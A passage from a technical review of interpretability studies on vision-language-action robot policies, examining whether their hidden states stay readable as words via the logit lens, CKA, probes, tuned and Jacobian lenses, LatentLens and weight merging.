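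Li decoded only layers 1 to 3 of an 18-layer backbone, while object names in ordinary VLMs tend to appear at image positions from the middle layers onward. π0 has no loss on words, so its late layers, which Li did not decode, would be the natural place to look for drift.

### Combining two tasks

Li also used the averaged states to get π0 to do tasks it had not seen. The policy could place the cream cheese in a bowl and could lift the bowl onto the cabinet, but it failed when told to move the cream cheese to the cabinet. Li built 20 new tasks of this kind, in which the policy had learned to reach both the pick-up place and the destination, but never one after the other.

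The method keeps the new instruction as the prompt and adds a changing mixture of two familiar tasks to its hidden states. With T¹ and T² as the averaged states of the two tasks, the update at time step i is

```
h  ←  h + (1 − α)(T¹ − T²) + α(T² − T¹),     α = i / λ, at most 1
```

At the start, α is 0, so the method adds the first task's states and subtracts the second's. Halfway through, the two terms cancel, which leaves the hidden states unchanged. By step λ, where λ is usually the average length of a LIBERO run, the method adds the second task's states and subtracts the first's.

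| Method | Ten tasks based on LIBERO-Goal | Ten tasks based on LIBERO-Spatial | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 with the new instruction | 2% | 16% | 9% |
| Switching between the two familiar instructions | 72% | 66% | 69% |
| New instruction with mixed states | 85% | 81% | 83% |
| Spaces with mixed states | 33% | 18% | 25% |

Li concludes that π0 has learned separate skills that it can't combine by itself. The second row suggests that combining them doesn't require much access to the hidden states, since π0 already achieves 69% when it is given the first familiar instruction in ordinary words and then switched to the second. Using the mixed states adds 14 points, but they work well only if π0 is also given the new instruction.

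Other policies did poorly on the new tasks too. UniVLA succeeded on 21%, π0-FAST on 15% and OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, on 1%. Li also tried mixing states in π0-FAST. The robot tended towards the right behaviour, but the FAST decoder often failed to turn the model's output into valid actions.

Li changed the states in only one layer of π0 at a time, and doing so in any of several early layers gave a success rate above 20%. The rate began to fall after layer 6, then recovered to 10% at layer 16. An early change has an advantage because it also affects every later layer, and the action expert reads from all of them. The higher success rates therefore don't necessarily mean that the early layers hold more information about the task.

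### "Cream cheese" as a place

Some of the new tasks included objects that had not appeared in that scene during training. In one, Li put orange juice where the wine bottle had stood during training and moved the wine bottle to the cream cheese's old place. The task was to put the orange juice on the stove. To make π0 pick it up, Li used the embeddings and averaged states of "put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet".

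Both inputs referred to the wine bottle, which was still within reach, but the arm went to where the bottle had been and picked up the orange juice. Across four tasks of this kind, the approach succeeded in 85% of 40 runs.

Li calls this "spatial overfitting". In π0, "cream cheese" means whatever is where the cream cheese was in the demonstrations. Training does little to prevent this, because if an object is always in the same place, a rule based on its location produces the same movements, and so the same loss, as a rule based on its appearance.

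Li then ran two tests on LIBERO-Object with ordinary instructions. Five of its ten tasks have the target in the centre of the scene, and the other five have it in the top-right corner. In the first test, Li used the instruction "pick up the cream cheese" for every central target and "pick up the alphabet soup" for every target in the corner. In the second, Li moved the targets.

| Test | π0 | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA |
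|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only two instructions | 94% | 86% | 99% | 90% |
| Target moved elsewhere | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the target had moved, the arms still went to its original place, picked up whatever was there and put it in the basket.

The two-instruction test is weaker evidence for Li's account than it looks, because the instruction always matched the target's location. The policies might have ignored the instruction and recognised the scene. Jiang and colleagues' results on LIBERO-Object support this possibility, since their policies mostly went for the original object even when the instruction named another. A better test would use the "cream cheese" instruction in scenes with the target in the corner.

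The orange juice experiment doesn't have this problem. All LIBERO-Goal tasks share one layout, so the scene doesn't identify the task and the policy has to rely on the instruction. In this experiment, the words do select a place.

This also makes the decoded prompts' results on LIBERO-Object less impressive. A prompt there has to convey at most which of two places to go to, and the image may already make that clear. A policy that handled the objects well but picked one of the two places at random would succeed about half the time, and the policy succeeded 56% of the time with the layer-3 prompts. The 66% success rate on LIBERO-Goal is better evidence that a decoded prompt can convey a task, because the ten tasks there share a scene and the policy succeeded only 16% of the time with a blank prompt.

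A hidden state that decodes to a readable word can therefore have a different role in the policy than it had in the VLM. If the lens decodes a state at an instruction position in π0 as "cheese", the word fits the input, but the policy may use that state to find a spot on the table.

### Image positions after robot training

In four of the new tasks, Li also used the logit lens to highlight the parts of the camera image that contributed most to the instruction states. The highlights fell on the destination and the robot arm. The object to be picked up was highlighted less than these, or no more than the other objects around it. Li takes this as a sign that π0 can't recognise objects, perhaps because it connects language and vision poorly.

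The highlights fit the behaviour in the orange juice experiment, but they are only examples, with no scores and no matching pictures from PaliGemma. Lens maps are often weak in ordinary VLMs too, so π0 may have inherited the problem.

Searches up to December 2026, which were not exhaustive, found no later study that applies the logit lens layer by layer to a VLA's hidden states. In the nearest work, Hackett and colleagues compared a VLM with its robot-trained descendant at every layer, but they tested for depth instead of words. Häon and colleagues found words in a policy's weights rather than its hidden states, and Jiang and colleagues' action lens outputs movements instead of words.

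## Does readability differ between fully fine-tuned, co-trained and insulated models?

A limited search found no study that uses the logit lens to compare matched models that were fully fine-tuned, co-trained or insulated. The available studies measure the overall similarity of hidden states, train probes on them, or ask the policies questions in words. None of these methods shows whether a hidden state decodes to fitting words. Their results also conflict on which training recipe preserves language best.

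### Similarity scores and word readouts

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a common measure of how much training has changed a layer. Researchers run two models on the same inputs and collect the hidden states from one layer in two matrices, X and Y, with one row per input. They subtract the average row from each matrix and compute

```
CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )
```

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It is high if inputs with similar states in one model also have similar states in the other.

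CKA ignores rotation. Suppose robot training applies the same rotation R to every state, so Y = XR and RRᵀ is the identity matrix. Then

```
YYᵀ     = X R Rᵀ Xᵀ = XXᵀ
‖XᵀY‖²  = tr(XXᵀ · YYᵀ) = tr(XXᵀ · XXᵀ) = ‖XᵀX‖²
‖YᵀY‖   = ‖XᵀX‖
CKA     = ‖XᵀX‖² / ‖XᵀX‖² = 1
```

The logit lens does depend on rotation because, as *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) notes, its readout is frozen. In the earlier toy vocabulary, a quarter turn changes every reading:

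| Original state | Lens reading | State after the turn | Lens reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 1) | plate | (−1, 7) | cup |
| (1, 7) | cup | (−7, 1) | left |
| (−5, −5) | left | (5, −5) | plate |

The CKA between the two sets of states is exactly 1, yet all three words are wrong. CKA also misses any shift that all the states share, because it subtracts the average state. If robot training pushed every state the same distance towards the action tokens, those tokens could fill the top ranks of the lens while CKA stayed at 1.

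A low CKA can also be misleading. Suppose the three original states keep their existing numbers but gain a third that doesn't affect any word's score, such as the position of the arm. If that number is 20, −20 and 0 for the three states, CKA falls to 0.44, but the top word for each state stays the same.

### Drift in π0.5 and OpenVLA

*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren et al., 2026) used CKA to compare three checkpoints each of π0.5 and OpenVLA: the original VLM, the policy after general robot training, and the policy after fine-tuning on LIBERO. It averaged each input's hidden states over the image positions, the text positions or both, and then averaged the CKA scores over layers. The text inputs were neutral descriptions, such as "A photo of a robot" followed by the task, rather than the prompts the policies normally act on.

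In π0.5, the text states drifted more than the image states. In OpenVLA, the text states stayed largely the same, while the image states and the joint average changed most. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the training losses, since π0.5 had text targets and OpenVLA did not.

One possible explanation is that text targets apply at the positions where the model writes an answer, while Shi and colleagues measured the positions that hold the prompt. No loss directly trains those prompt positions to keep their old format. A state can also drift without becoming less word-like. π0.5 learned to turn broad commands into subtasks, so its states for "clean the bedroom" could move far from PaliGemma's and still decode to fitting words.

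The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the training recipe, because the two policies started from different VLMs and learned from different robot data, and only π0.5 has an action expert. Their attention differs too. Image and prompt positions attend to each other in π0.5, while OpenVLA uses causal attention. Shi and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the similarity between image and text states fluctuates more from layer to layer in π0.5. The LIBERO fine-tuning may also have exposed π0.5's backbone to the action expert's gradients.

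CKA also has limits. The four standard LIBERO suites contain only 40 instructions, so much of the variation in the text states may come from the images that the text positions attend to. Shi and colleagues caution that CKA depends on the dataset and the averaging method, and they had no random-feature baseline.

### How the instruction reaches the actions

Shi and colleagues also blocked attention between groups of positions, in every layer at once, and measured success over 200 runs per suite:

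| Policy | Blocked attention | Long | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| π0.5 | Actions to text | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| π0.5 | Actions to images | 0% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | Between images and text | 0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| π0.5 | Between images and text, and actions to text | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |
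| OpenVLA | None | 58.0% | 74.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| OpenVLA | Actions to text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA | Actions to images | 1.0% | 16.0% | 44.0% | 32.5% |

Blocking the actions' access to the text barely affected π0.5 on three of the four suites, but π0.5 still used the instruction. All LIBERO-Goal tasks share the same layout, so a policy needs the instruction to tell them apart. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a different policy without instructions, and it succeeded on only 9.8% of attempts at LIBERO-Goal, compared with 86.0% to 99.6% on the other suites. π0.5 scored 96.5% on LIBERO-Goal with that access blocked, so the instruction must have reached the actions through the image positions, which can attend to the text.

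The text drift in π0.5 is therefore weak evidence about the hidden states its actions depend on most. A logit lens study of π0.5 should focus on the image positions, using real robot prompts.

In OpenVLA, the image tokens come before the prompt and cannot attend to it, so the instruction can reach the action tokens only through the text positions. Blocking access to those positions reduced success to zero on every suite. But the block also covered fixed wording such as "What action should the robot take to", so the result doesn't show how much the instruction itself mattered.

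The same problem affects π0.5's low score on LIBERO-Long. Blocking access to only the instruction left success at 86.0%, while blocking access to only a start marker and a line break reduced it to 57.5%. Some failures also seem to come from disruption rather than missing information. Blocking attention between images and text reduced success to zero. Success rose to 71.5% when the actions' access to the text was also blocked, apparently because the text states computed without images had disrupted the action expert.

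### Several recipes on one backbone

*Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (Dalal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a matched comparison. Several of its models start from the same VLM, whose language model has 0.5 billion parameters. The standard recipe uses only a loss on continuous actions, whose gradients enter the backbone, as in π0. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small matrices added to the existing weights, so it is not full fine-tuning.

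The paper's own method, Anchor-Align, adds two losses. Anchoring runs a frozen copy of the VLM on the same inputs and penalises the mean squared difference between its hidden states and the policy's at every layer. Alignment trains the last prompt position to predict the direction of the arm's next movement as one of six words, such as "left" or "up".

After standard training, the CKA between the policy's text states and the original VLM's fell most in the last of 24 layers, to 0.34. Anchor-Align kept a CKA of 0.91, but if that figure is an average over layers, the gap at the last layer could be larger or smaller. Anchoring alone kept an average of 0.95. We would expect the late layers to collapse like this when training includes no loss on words, though we can't tell from CKA whether the words became unreadable.

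Anchoring gives a better reason than the CKA score to expect readable words from the anchored models, because it penalises rotation. The quarter turn that takes (7, 1) to (−1, 7) leaves CKA at 1 but creates a mean squared difference of 50. Dalal and colleagues also kept the language head frozen, so a lens would apply the original matrix to states that the loss had kept close to their original values.

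The comparison includes a model described only as "the co-trained VLA". Like a frozen backbone, it kept its text states close to the VLM's but gained little information about actions. If it is the group's own model with co-training and insulation, this result is the closest available evidence that the combination preserves hidden states better than standard training on the same backbone.

It would still be a limited guide to π0.5, which was trained for far longer. The group's insulated model also controlled the robot worse than the standard one. It had a 48.5% success rate, against 61.0% for the standard model, on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with reworded instructions, different objects and swapped positions. By contrast, Driess and colleagues had found that insulated models usually performed as well as π0 or better. Dalal and colleagues suggest that training on general web questions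 may compete with learning the details of a specific task.

#### Information about actions

To measure how much information about movement the hidden states contained, Dalal and colleagues averaged them over all positions and trained a linear probe to predict the robot's actions. With Anchor-Align, the probe reached an R² of 0.60 at layer 22, the highest of any method they tested (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). Hidden states can therefore stay close to the VLM's and still gain information about actions.

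A second probe predicted the direction of movement from the last prompt position. It was right 43.8% of the time on the original VLM, 86.0% after standard training and 94.4% with Anchor-Align. On a LIBERO suite the probe was not trained on, its accuracy fell to 22.8%, 21.4% and 30.3%, compared with about 17% for guessing. Most of what the probe learned was therefore specific to one suite.

Alignment resembles training the model for the logit lens, except that a learned matrix sits between the hidden state and the language head. This matrix could undo a rotation of the hidden state, so a correct prediction of "left" doesn't guarantee that the plain logit lens would read "left" from the same state.

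The choice of words did affect success, though. Dalal and colleagues retrained the model with a wrong but consistent word for each direction. Average success on LIBERO-PRO was 71.9% with the correct words and 68.1% with anchoring but no words. It was 61.4% when "forward" became "right" and 63.3% when it became "purple", with similar swaps for the other directions. If the six words were only arbitrary labels to the backbone, the wrong ones should have worked about as well as the correct ones. This suggests that the words' original meanings were still somewhat connected to the states used for control.

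### Visual concepts in OpenVLA

*Don't Blind Your VLA* looked for damage to visual concepts in OpenVLA. The researchers showed models photographs of cups, bottles and knives, asked whether they saw the object, and made two-dimensional t-SNE plots of the hidden states at the object's name. The states formed separate clusters in Prismatic, the VLM OpenVLA was built on, but overlapped in OpenVLA. Because t-SNE distorts distances, the overlap does not prove that the states had become indistinguishable.

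They also trained a linear probe to classify photographs into 100 categories. It was right 79.88% of the time on the released OpenVLA and 77.48% after further robot training, a drop of only 2.4 points. With an added training loss that kept OpenVLA's image states similar to those of a separate vision model, accuracy rose to 82.13%. These figures don't include Prismatic, so they show the effect of a second round of robot training, not of turning the VLM into a policy. A linear probe could also stay accurate while words became harder to read from the hidden states.

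The third test did compare OpenVLA with Prismatic. Prismatic had to say whether a board with a given sign was present and where it was, while OpenVLA had to put a carrot on that board.

| Kind of sign | Prismatic | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 69% | 69% |
| Odd or even number | 45% | 43% |
| Laundry symbol | 37% | 30% |
| Shape | 59% | 40% |
| Traffic sign | 48% | 29% |
| Arrow | 47% | 26% |
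| Weather | 62% | 32% |
| Public information | 62% | 24% |

The tasks differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But the movement was equally difficult for every kind of sign, and the colour score did not fall, so that difficulty probably doesn't explain the larger drops. The researchers suggest that OpenVLA forgot concepts that are rare in robot data. A lens study could test this by checking whether "red" stays readable in OpenVLA while "sunny" does not.

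Adding the same paper's loss to a π0.5 model that started from an insulated checkpoint raised success on the LIBERO suites by 0.8 to 2.6 points, compared with 5.2 to 12.6 points for OpenVLA. Insulation may have left less damage to repair, but π0.5 also had less room to improve because it already scored above 91% on every suite.

### Answers in words

*Actions as Language* tested whether policies could still answer questions about images. Its own policy, VLM2VLA, writes its movements as ordinary text, while the AT version replaces the digits with action tokens. Both use LoRA on Gemma 3. The table gives scores on five of the paper's 12 benchmarks:

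| Model | MMBench (English) | TextVQA | DocVQA | AI2D | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic | 66.2 | 42.5 | 17.5 | 54.6 | 16.7 |
| OpenVLA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 76.9 | 68.9 | 80.6 | 78.5 | 55.1 |
| VLM2VLA | 68.5 | 64.9 | 78.4 | 74.0 | 58.3 |
| VLM2VLA-AT | 70.9 | 64.2 | 74.6 | 74.1 | 41.8 |
| MolmoAct (co-trained) | 55.1 | 57.5 | 58.7 | 2.0 | 55.9 |
| π0.5 (co-trained) | 6.8 | 10.0 | 4.6 | 27.0 | 5.1 |

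OpenVLA scored zero on 10 of the 12 benchmarks. Some of these are multiple-choice tests, where random guessing would earn some points, so OpenVLA was probably not producing answers in a usable form. A policy trained only to output action tokens may also answer questions with action tokens, even if its image states still decode to the right words. Shi and colleagues also caution that poor text from a policy can reflect a changed output format.

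π0.5's low scores are more surprising, since its training included image-text data throughout. The paper concludes that co-training does not guarantee protection against forgetting. But it gives no scores for PaliGemma, so it is unclear how much π0.5 lost and how much it never had. MolmoAct's results show how uneven co-trained models can be, with 55.9 on questions about charts but only 2.0 on questions about diagrams.

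The paper credits LoRA for VLM2VLA's good scores because the AT version also kept them. But Dalal and colleagues' standard recipe also used LoRA, and it lost 94% of the original accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about images, within 10,000 steps. Anchor-Align kept about 65% of the original accuracy. Training targets may explain the difference between VLM2VLA and the standard recipe. Both versions of VLM2VLA learned to describe subtasks and motion plans in words, based on the robot's images, while the standard recipe had no text targets. The models also differ greatly in size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

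*LangForce* provides another example. Lian and colleagues gave a maths problem to a policy built from the VLM Qwen3-VL and a flow-matching action network. It started sensibly and then produced repetitive nonsense. Their own version, trained with an extra loss, solved the problem. They attribute this to making the actions depend more on language. The extra term, which training maximises, is

```
log p(instruction | image, action queries) − sg( log p(instruction | image) )
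```

The action queries are learned positions that collect information for the action network. The stop-gradient operator sg removes the second part of the training objective from the gradient, leaving ordinary next-word training on the instruction. A simpler explanation is therefore that LangForce kept its language because it had a text target on robot images. The paper shows only a few examples of this behaviour, so it's hard to say how reliable the difference is.

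### Good answers and readable states during control

A model can give good text answers even if most of its hidden states are unreadable, because the unembedding matrix only has to decode the final-layer state at the answering position. Its hidden states may also stay readable as words for questions but not for robot prompts.

During robot runs, Dalal and colleagues prompted each policy to name which of six directions the gripper should move in next. They then checked whether the answer matched the movement the policy made.

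| Policy | Answer matched the movement |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 16.8% |
| Co-training with insulation | 14.3% |
| MolmoAct | 13.2% |
| Anchor-Align | 78.4% |

The first three results are no better than guessing. Co-training and insulation did not connect the policy's answers to its actions, even though their purpose is to preserve language. Anchor-Align had a large advantage because its training included the same six words. The original VLM may also have been poor at such questions, so the low scores are not evidence that robot training broke an existing connection.

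VLM2VLA-AT shows a similar gap on a real robot. It answered questions about as well as VLM2VLA, but when told to pick up the item above a picture of the cartoon character Ash Ketchum, it succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 60% for VLM2VLA. Knowledge that a policy can express in words may therefore have less influence on its movements than on its answers.

### Evidence for each recipe

The confidence ratings below are judgements about logit-lens readability, and only the one for the frozen backbone follows directly from how the model works.

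| Recipe | Evidence | Type of measure | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action tokens, robot data only | OpenVLA's image states drifted more than its text states. It scored zero on most question sets and did worse with unfamiliar signs. | CKA, text answers, robot success | Low to moderate that some visual words become harder to read |
| Continuous action loss through the backbone | Text CKA fell to 0.34 in the last layer. One policy lost 94% of its question-answering accuracy and another wrote nonsense. | CKA, text answers | Moderate that late text states become less readable |
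| Co-training with insulation | π0.5's text states drifted and its answers were poor. A smaller co-trained model, possibly insulated, stayed close to its VLM. | CKA, text answers | Low, because the results conflict |
| LoRA with written subtasks and plans | VLM2VLA kept most of its question-answering ability with or without action tokens. | Text answers | Low to moderate that words stay readable during control |
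| Text target on the robot's instructions | LangForce kept coherent text where its baseline did not. | A few text examples | Low |
| Anchoring to the original states | CKA stayed at 0.91 or above, and the loss penalises rotation. | CKA, training loss | Moderate to high that most words stay readable |
| Frozen backbone | The weights do not change. | Follows from the design | Certain that readings match the original VLM on the same inputs |

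## If the words disappear, has the concept gone?

"Bowl" can disappear from the logit lens's readings even though bowls and plates still produce different states, and Li's unreadable prompts still directed π0. OpenVLA scored zero on most sets of questions about images, and the late text states of some fine-tuned policies drifted far from the original VLM's, but neither result shows that a backbone has stopped distinguishing a bowl from a plate.

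### Five causes of a failed readout

Suppose each of a policy's hidden states has four numbers, and its vocabulary consists of "bowl", "plate" and one action token. The unembedding matrix rows for these tokens are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), respectively. After robot training, the state at a bowl patch is (0, 0, 3, 1) and the state at a plate patch is (0, 0, 3, −1). Normalisation divides both states by 1.58, and the lens gives them the same scores of 0 for "bowl", 0 for "plate" and 1.9 for the action token.

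The logit lens gives the same output for both objects, although the fourth number in the hidden state is positive for bowls and negative for plates, because no token's row in the unembedding matrix gives that number any weight. A later layer or an action expert could still use it.

The word would also disappear if training had changed the states or the matrix in other ways:

| Cause | Bowl state | Plate state | Where the difference remains |
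|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | (0, 0, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 3, 0) | Nowhere |
| Moved | (0, 0, 3, 1) | (0, 0, 3, −1) | In the fourth number |
| Crowded out by action tokens | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 3, 0) | In the ranking of words alone |
| Changed matrix | (3, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 0, 0) | In a readout with the base VLM's matrix |

A fifth cause is that the content never had a one-token name. A policy may represent that its gripper is 7 cm from the bowl, but no single token means that. Even ordinary words can lack a single token. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a token-based readout of a language model showed "blackmail" only as "black" and "photosynthesis" only as "phot".

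Ranking words separately from action tokens will show whether action tokens have crowded words out of the top ranks. Applying the unembedding matrices from both before and after action training will identify most cases where words disappeared because the matrix changed. It is harder to tell whether a concept has been erased or has moved elsewhere in the hidden states.

#### Weakly read directions

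With a real vocabulary, the lens rarely misses a direction completely. That would happen only if the direction had the same dot product with every unembedding row, and PaliGemma has 257,152 rows for states of 2,048 numbers. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the unembedding rows of their models by another matrix and found that the resulting rows typically span the whole space of hidden states, which is possible only if the original rows span it too.

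A direction that the matrix reads weakly is more realistic. If the row for "bowl" were (1, 0, 0, 0.01), its score would be 0.006 at bowl patches and −0.006 at plate patches. These scores are enough to rank the words correctly when there are only two, but in a full vocabulary, much larger differences between unrelated tokens would hide such a small signal.

The scores can therefore contain information that the top words don't show. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three VLMs yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contained a blue sphere, then trained linear probes on the highest token scores at the answer. With enough scores, the probes could reliably tell the sphere's size and material, which the question had not mentioned, and could tell something about other objects. The same test would suit a robot policy whose top words make no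 sense. One could train a probe on the word scores at bowl and plate patches and check whether it can separate them.

### Readouts that allow for a changed format

Several other readouts can find content that the logit lens misses. For a hidden state h after layer ℓ, they compute

```
tuned lens      softmax( W_U · norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ) )
Jacobian lens   softmax( W_U · norm(J_ℓ h) ),   J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ
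LatentLens      the texts whose stored states r have the highest cosine(h, r)
linear probe    W h + b
```

#### The tuned lens

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) train a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ for each layer so that the reading at that layer matches the model's final distribution as closely as possible. They developed the method because the logit lens failed on several language models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers.

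A tuned lens can also transfer to a fine-tuned model. Belrose and colleagues fitted one on LLaMA and applied it to Vicuna, a chat model made from LLaMA. Its mismatch with Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens fitted on Vicuna itself on general text, and not significantly different on conversations. This is encouraging for comparing models before and after action training, but chat training still teaches the model to predict words, and robot training may not.

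The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, which is also a problem for robot policies. In the four-number example, both objects lead to the same action token, so a tuned lens fitted on the policy can match the output perfectly while ignoring the fourth number. On OpenVLA's action positions, it would learn to predict action tokens from earlier layers.

Gurnee and colleagues found a similar weakness in the tuned lens when they used it on language models. It tended to show the eventual answer from early layers onward and to miss the intermediate steps. In the earliest layers, its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from b_ℓ, which is the same for every input. Krojer and colleagues tried the tuned lens on VLMs, and it did not make image positions more readable.

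#### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, from Gurnee and colleagues, uses a matrix J_ℓ that describes how a small change in the state after layer ℓ changes the final state, at the same position and at later ones, averaged over 1,000 text prompts. The method needs no labels and doesn't train the matrix to match the output. For a prompt about the planet Mars whose answer was "red", the lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers but only fragments before that.

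Ni and Zou also applied the Jacobian lens to their models that had adopted a majority's wrong answer. For three of the four, the top-100 shares of the unstated name, minus those of a control name, were:

| Model | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 85 points above control | 6 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 22 points | 0 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 24 points | 5 points |

In a comparison of ranks without a cutoff, the Jacobian lens kept its advantage on Qwen3.5-4B, lost it on Qwen3.6-27B and did slightly worse than the logit lens on Gemma. The logit lens had read the name weakly on Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma instead of missing it. On the fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, both lenses found almost nothing.

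The Jacobian lens produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, and it can only name single tokens. For a token-based policy, its readings also depend on the prompts used for averaging. Averaging over robot prompts would mainly measure the push towards action tokens, while averaging over captions would make words more likely to appear. In π0, the calculation has to pass through the last layer, whose output the robot training did not use.

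With either lens, researchers can reuse the base VLM's fitted matrices or compute new ones on the policy. Reusing the old matrices tests whether the concept can still be read in its old format. If only the new matrices produce "bowl", the concept has probably moved to a format that the backbone can still turn into words.

#### LatentLens

LatentLens, by Krojer and colleagues, compares image states with states from real sentences instead of with vocabulary rows. They ran about three million image captions through the language model and stored states from eight layers. The method then matches each image state to the captions with the most similar stored states. For instance, a patch of a clock tower matched the word "clocks" in a caption about a tower with clocks.

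Across the 15 VLMs, LatentLens gave a fitting description for 68% of image positions on average, compared with 24% for the logit lens. The gain was smaller in some models, and LatentLens reached only 33–35% in two of the larger ones. If logit-lens readability drops after robot training, then, the drop is in a measure that already missed most of the readable content.

The two methods can differ because the logit lens sometimes shows a likely next word instead of the content of the patch. At a patch containing the printed word "couch", for example, LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato", presumably because "couch potato" is a common phrase.

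LatentLens should also still work if robot training rotated every state in the backbone. Running the captions through the policy would rotate the text states too, so the cosine similarities would stay the same. LatentLens could still fail if training changed image and text states differently, as the CKA results for π0.5 and OpenVLA suggest.

The 68% figure is based on a lenient standard, because the automated judge also accepted words for things elsewhere in the image and words that were only conceptually related. The method always returns some nearest caption, so it needs a control for chance matches. Krojer and colleagues tested only ordinary VLMs and did not check whether the descriptions correspond to anything that affects a model's behaviour.

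### When the readout learns the answer itself

A linear probe with W = (0, 0, 0, 1) can find the fourth number in the example. However, a probe can also learn something from its training labels that the policy doesn't represent as a concept. Belrose and colleagues trained their lens on the model's own output instead of true labels partly to avoid this risk.

The simplest form of the problem is overfitting. With 2,048 numbers per state, a linear probe can fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 2,049 examples, unless the states happen to line up in a special way. Testing on new frames catches overfitting but not shortcuts. If every bowl in the data sits in the same kitchen, the probe can learn to detect the kitchen instead of the bowl. A better test uses new kitchens and, in each one, swaps the bowl for a plate without changing anything else.

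Non-linear probes are riskier because the states at image positions contain a lot of visual detail, and a large enough probe could learn to recognise bowls from that detail by itself. Researchers can estimate how much the probe contributes by training the same probe on shuffled labels and on the image encoder's output before the backbone processes it.

Probes also normally succeed. Fedzechkina and colleagues trained linear probes on full hidden states and recovered nearly every property they tested with near-maximum accuracy, whether or not the question was about that property. The main exception was the object's position in the image. A probe's failure would be more informative than its success, provided the same probe worked on the base VLM. Jiang and colleagues also found, by swapping instructions, that a policy can encode the target and still reach for something else.

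### Information without a one-word name

Robot policies contain much information that the logit lens could not express in a word. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on backbone states from OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5. They averaged each layer's states over all positions and, from these averages, predicted where the arm was, how it was turned, whether the gripper was open, and what the robot would do next.

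The probes recovered the arm's position with an R² of 0.81 to 1.00 and its orientation with 0.53 to 0.99. The next movement was harder to predict. π0.5 had the highest average R² for continuous quantities, but this is weak evidence of how its training compares with OpenVLA's, because the tests differed. The researchers tested OpenVLA only on BridgeData V2, a set of real-robot recordings, with a single image and no joint readings. They tested π0.5 on LIBERO and DROID, with whatever joint readings it supports. Action scores were about a third lower on the real DROID data than on the simulated LIBERO data, a larger difference than any between architectures.

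The comparison also doesn't include a base VLM, so it can't show whether robot training added this information or preserved it. Some of the information may not come from the images, since a backbone that receives the arm's joint readings could pass them on.

Buurmeijer and colleagues then used probe directions to steer π0.5. In one test, a real robot had to put something in a blender and could choose between a banana and a metal fork. The normal policy picked the banana in 52% of 50 runs, and the steered policy picked it every time. Amplifying value vectors raised the share only to 64%. The probe was trained on earlier runs, so its direction separates two outcomes. That direction could represent a place on the table just as easily as a kind of object, but the backbone evidently contained a distinction that could be used for steering without anyone naming it.

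#### Position, distance and contact in MolmoBot

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examined how MolmoBot, a policy with a separate action expert, represents this kind of information. MolmoBot's backbone gets no joint readings, so it must infer positions from camera images. The researchers moved the arm and the target object around in simulation, recorded the backbone's states, and tested their probes in houses held out from training.

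Three directions were enough for each position, and using more did not help. The R² was 0.92 for the gripper and 0.75 for the target. Moving the gripper along a straight line in the room moved the state along a nearly straight line within the gripper's three directions. The backbone therefore holds something like a map of the workspace, and a word such as "left" could capture only a small part of it.

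The backbone encoded distance to the target using one set of directions for distances under 15 cm and a nearly perpendicular set for 15 to 70 cm. Removing 32 of the long-range directions lowered the long-range R² from 0.84 to almost zero but left the short-range R² at 0.71. Single probes fitted to the whole range did worse than separate probes for each range, so a weak result from one probe can mean that the probe doesn't match how the backbone encodes the concept.

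A separate direction in the hidden states identified contact with the object, with 91.3% accuracy on ordinary states. Contact usually happens at a predictable moment, so the probe might only have learned to track the stage of the task. To rule this out, the researchers teleported the object into the gripper early or pulled it away during a grasp. The same direction still detected contact well above chance.

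The researchers also found gripper position and the two distance codes in π0.5 and in the policy MolmoAct2 on real DROID recordings, where they used distance to the eventual grasp point instead of distance to the object. Like Buurmeijer and colleagues in their probe work, they made no comparison with the original VLMs. The findings show what a word-based lens could miss in a working policy, but not what robot training did to the words that were there before.

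### Bringing language back by merging weights

Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, restored much of a policy's ability to answer questions by combining its weights with those of PaliGemma. For each weight matrix W, they calculated the change that robot training had made and split it into simple components, ordered from largest to smallest:

```
W_policy − W_VLM  =  Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ
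W_merged          =  W_VLM + Σ_k α_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ        (0 ≤ α_k ≤ 1)
```

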